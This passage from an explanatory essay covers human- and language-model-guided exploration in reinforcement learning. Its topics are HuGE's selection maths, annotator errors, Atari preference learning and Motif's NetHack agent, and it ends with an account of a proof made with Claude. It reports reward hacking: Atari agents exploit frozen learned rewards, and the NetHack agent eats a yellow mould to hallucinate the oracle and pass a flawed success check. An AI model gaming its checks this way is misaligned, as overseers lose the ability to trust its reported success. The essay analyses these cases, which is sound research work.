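The experiments with HuGE mostly avoided this difficulty because the annotators' answers were based on a known solution. The 109 volunteers saw a video of the robot completing the kitchen task, and their instructions listed its three steps. In the four-room maze, the robot starts in the room next to the goal but must go through the other two rooms to reach it. The simulated annotator put the start about 1.6 units from the goal, although the centres of neighbouring rooms are only about 0.5 units apart, so it evidently measured distance along the route. An annotator using straight-line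 distance would have rated the starting room as closer to the goal than the rooms the robot had to pass through.

HuGE selects states in proportion to e^(−α*d*), where *d* is the estimated distance to the goal, so it sometimes explores from states that look unpromising. Suppose the search must pass through a state that people have misjudged, with an estimated distance 5 units greater than that of a dead end. The table shows how often the search picks the necessary state relative to the dead end.

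| α | Relative frequency |
|---|---|
| 0 | equal |
| 0.5 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1/148 |
| 2 | 1/22,026 |

A real archive would contain many favoured states. With 100 of them and α at 1, the search picks the necessary state about once in 14,800 selections, compared with once in 101 for a search that did not use people's answers. Go-Explore makes about 5 million selections in an Atari game, so the misjudgement would only cause a delay. A robot that makes one attempt a minute would need over ten days to make 14,800 attempts, and each selection of the necessary state would give it only one chance to get further.

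The model fits its distances to annotators' answers, and a gap of 5 units means that annotators choose the dead end 99.3% of the time. At α = 1, the odds that the search picks one state over another equal the odds that annotators judge it closer. Soft selection therefore protects a stepping stone much better if some annotators recognise it than if none do.

A simple safeguard would be to ignore the estimates on a fixed share of selections. If the search chose uniformly among all 101 states 10% of the time, it would pick the necessary one about once in 950 selections. When the estimates are right, the search would lose at most a tenth of its guided attempts.

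It may also help to ask people which state is promising instead of which is closer. In Woolley and Stanley's maze experiment, users chose whatever looked promising. Few of the resulting robots ended in the major dead ends, and many stopped close together at junctions, where the users were looking for a robot that could turn the corner. But these users could see the whole maze, and Woolley and Stanley accept that only further experiments can settle whether people have similar insight into other tasks.

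### Choices the search never offers

People can choose only among the states the search has reached, however good their judgement. Ibarz and colleagues found that without demonstrations, human-style comparisons led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, extra comparisons didn't help. When an agent rarely earns a reward, most pairs of clips show nothing of interest, and the annotator can only call them equal.

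Adding just a fifth of the available demonstrations, typically a single game, made a significant difference. However, demonstrators have their own habits. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the score depends heavily on whether the player opens a tunnel and gets the ball behind the wall, which the expert never did. When the researchers automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's, performance in Breakout fell. Demonstrations also hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game that the expert played relatively poorly.

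Novelty search can offer people a wider choice without an expert's help, but the behaviour description limits what they see. In the maze, two robots that stop at the same spot count as the same even if one has learned to follow walls and the other got there by luck, so the user may never see the one that would make the better parent.

### Wrong and conflicting answers

Torne and colleagues simulated careless annotators in the four-room maze by adding random errors to the distances that the annotator program compared. At a noise level of 1, the learned estimates favoured three places, only one of which was the goal. The robot divided its exploration among them and learned to reach all three.

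Noise of 1 is large for a maze in which the start is 1.6 units from the goal. If 1 is the standard deviation and the errors are independent, an annotator would misjudge about 36% of comparisons between the centres of neighbouring rooms. A majority of 25 such answers would be wrong only about 7% of the time, because independent errors tend to cancel. But if all the annotators make the same error, such as judging by straight-line distance, more answers only increase the model's confidence in the wrong distances.

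In a related test, the annotator answered only when the two states differed by at least a set distance. When that distance was about one room, the robot still learned something useful, but clearly more slowly. It could also succeed when rounds of questions were anywhere from 1 to 500 episodes apart.

Human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. Adding errors at those rates to simulated answers reduced performance only slightly in most games, but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Few comparisons in that game contain any information about the reward, so each wrong one probably matters more.

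None of these tests covers disagreement about the goal itself. The kitchen volunteers all had the same goal. If half of them had wanted the microwave open and half shut, their answers would have split evenly, and the model would have learned that the two states were equally close to the goal.

Torne and colleagues' claim that HuGE eventually converges to the best policy rests on the noise tests and an informal argument, which holds only under certain conditions:

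- Every stored state keeps some chance of selection, so α and the estimated distances have to stay finite.
- The robot can get back to the state that the search selects.
- Random actions from the necessary states sometimes lead further.
- The robot can keep making attempts, so no accident puts an end to the search.
- The network can learn a reliable policy from the trajectories that reach the goal.

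"Best" here means reaching the goal by the end of the episode, not necessarily by the shortest route. The conditions also don't limit how long the search takes. A state that the search selects once in a million attempts satisfies the first condition, but a robot may never make that many attempts.

### When a judgement becomes a reward

An agent trained to maximise a reward learned from people's answers can learn to exploit the reward's mistakes. The table compares this approach with HuGE in the six simulated tasks of Torne and colleagues, where a hand-written distance formula supplied the answers. It shows the average distance left to the goal after training, so lower is better. The units differ between tasks. The last three columns use PPO.

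| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from answers | Formula as reward | Reward only at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 30.4 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 7.63 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Building a castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.75 |

In the two mazes, PPO did well with the formula itself as the reward but much worse with a reward learned from comparisons based on that formula. The problem there was therefore in learning the reward, not in the formula. The learned reward also didn't take the goal as an input, which may explain part of the difference. In the two building tasks, even the formula failed as a reward.

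Ibarz and colleagues observed agents exploiting learned rewards. For each Atari game, they took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. These agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents with the fixed reward model found behaviour that earned more and more predicted reward while their real scores collapsed.

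Continuing to ask for comparisons largely fixed this, because the annotator could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training. The remedy depends on the annotator recognising the problem in 1.7-second clips. In most of these experiments, the annotator was a program with access to the game's real score, so it would not have rated an exploit as good play by mistake, as a person might.

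The human annotators caused some problems by trying to help the agent. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Human comparisons gave clearly worse results than automatic ones in all three games. They gave better results only in Beamrider, probably because the annotators' shaping happened to help there.

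### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

A useful guide can also lead an agent to a flaw in the task's own reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. They used a language model, Llama 2, instead of human annotators to compare 500,000 pairs of the game's short messages, such as "The door opens." A second network learned a reward from these comparisons. They divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so the agent gained little by repeating one event.

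In the hardest task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon, and the game gave no reward until it did. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without demonstrations. Motif's agent, which received both the learned reward and the task's reward, succeeded in about 30% of games. (*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account, puts the figure at 40%.)

The agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters appear to change into other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this.

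The success check was flawed because it relied on appearances. An agent trained only on the task's reward never discovered the trick. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the researchers suspected the learned reward had made the agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, better exploration helped it find a loophole instead of the intended solution. Anyone who watched a few of the successful games would have noticed the trick, but it couldn't be detected from the success rate alone.

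Klissarov and colleagues then changed the check so that the agent had to reach the oracle without hallucinating. The agent still solved the task, though less often. In a separate test, they kept the flawed check and reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much. The agent then learned to go down through the dungeon as intended, but nobody could have predicted from the two sets of instructions which one would lead to the trick.

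### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A person making 750 comparisons an hour would have needed about 670 hours to make Motif's 500,000. Language models make it practical to judge every state in an archive, or every new task that a program invents for an agent. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using language models as models of what people find interesting. Many tasks are learnable but not worth learning, such as picking up five objects after the agent has already learned to pick up four. People usually recognize such tasks immediately, but nobody has a formula for identifying them.

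*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to tasks whose environments a language model writes as code. Because models at the time couldn't process the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, the system showed the model only a few related tasks when asking it for a new one. The model then compared its proposal with a fixed number of the most similar tasks in the archive. This comparison relies on the observation that models are often better at judging ideas than at producing good ones.

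A language model's judgements are easy to collect in large numbers, but they aren't independent. If one model answers half a million questions, any systematic mistake runs through all the answers, as it would if one person had answered them instead of a crowd. Larger models may make fewer mistakes. In one of Motif's simpler tasks, reaching the third level of the dungeon, success rates rose with the size of the model that made the comparisons.

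Models can also apply human advice where it doesn't fit. Llama 2 encouraged the NetHack agent to seek out armour and weapons, as a human player would, but in the version of the game used for scoring, the agent had no action for using them. Without the penalty for repeated messages, the agent got stuck in endless loops, looking for things it couldn't use. A model trained on human writing may similarly dismiss a stepping stone that people have always dismissed.

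Some of what the model copied was desirable. Agents trained on the game's score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points. Agents trained on Llama 2's preferences did so in 33.4% of games, although this figure varied widely between runs.

It is harder to tell how closely models agree with people about which states are promising. Earle and colleagues compared finished collections in their reconstruction of Picbreeder, but two collections can be equally varied even if they came from quite different choices. Intelligent Go-Explore showed that GPT-4 chose states better than chance, but a model can do that without agreeing closely with people. A more direct test would show people and models the same early states from finished searches, then check which group picked the states that had led to good results.

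### Guiding a search beyond one's own expertise

A person may start a search with better judgement than the machine but lose that advantage as the search goes on. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and dates the steps in his timeline from 6 October to 16 November.

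Alpöge says he worked towards combining two ideas that were already present in a simpler setting, and guided the work to a situation analogous to that one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is a long chain of constructions in the argument. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expects the answer to astonish other mathematicians.

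Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasizes the human contribution and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account suggests that his choice of direction mattered, but it is one person's report of one success, with no comparison to Claude working alone or with a less expert guide. It therefore can't show how much of the guidance was necessary, or at what point it stopped helping.

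The proof's correctness doesn't depend on that account, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate checks on the proof's 175,187 files and found no errors. Understanding the proof is taking longer. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

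A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem. Someone still has to decide which unfinished argument deserves more work. Alpöge made that decision early in the search, when he could compare the problem with a simpler one he understood. By the end, he was relying on Claude for ideas he could not have supplied himself.
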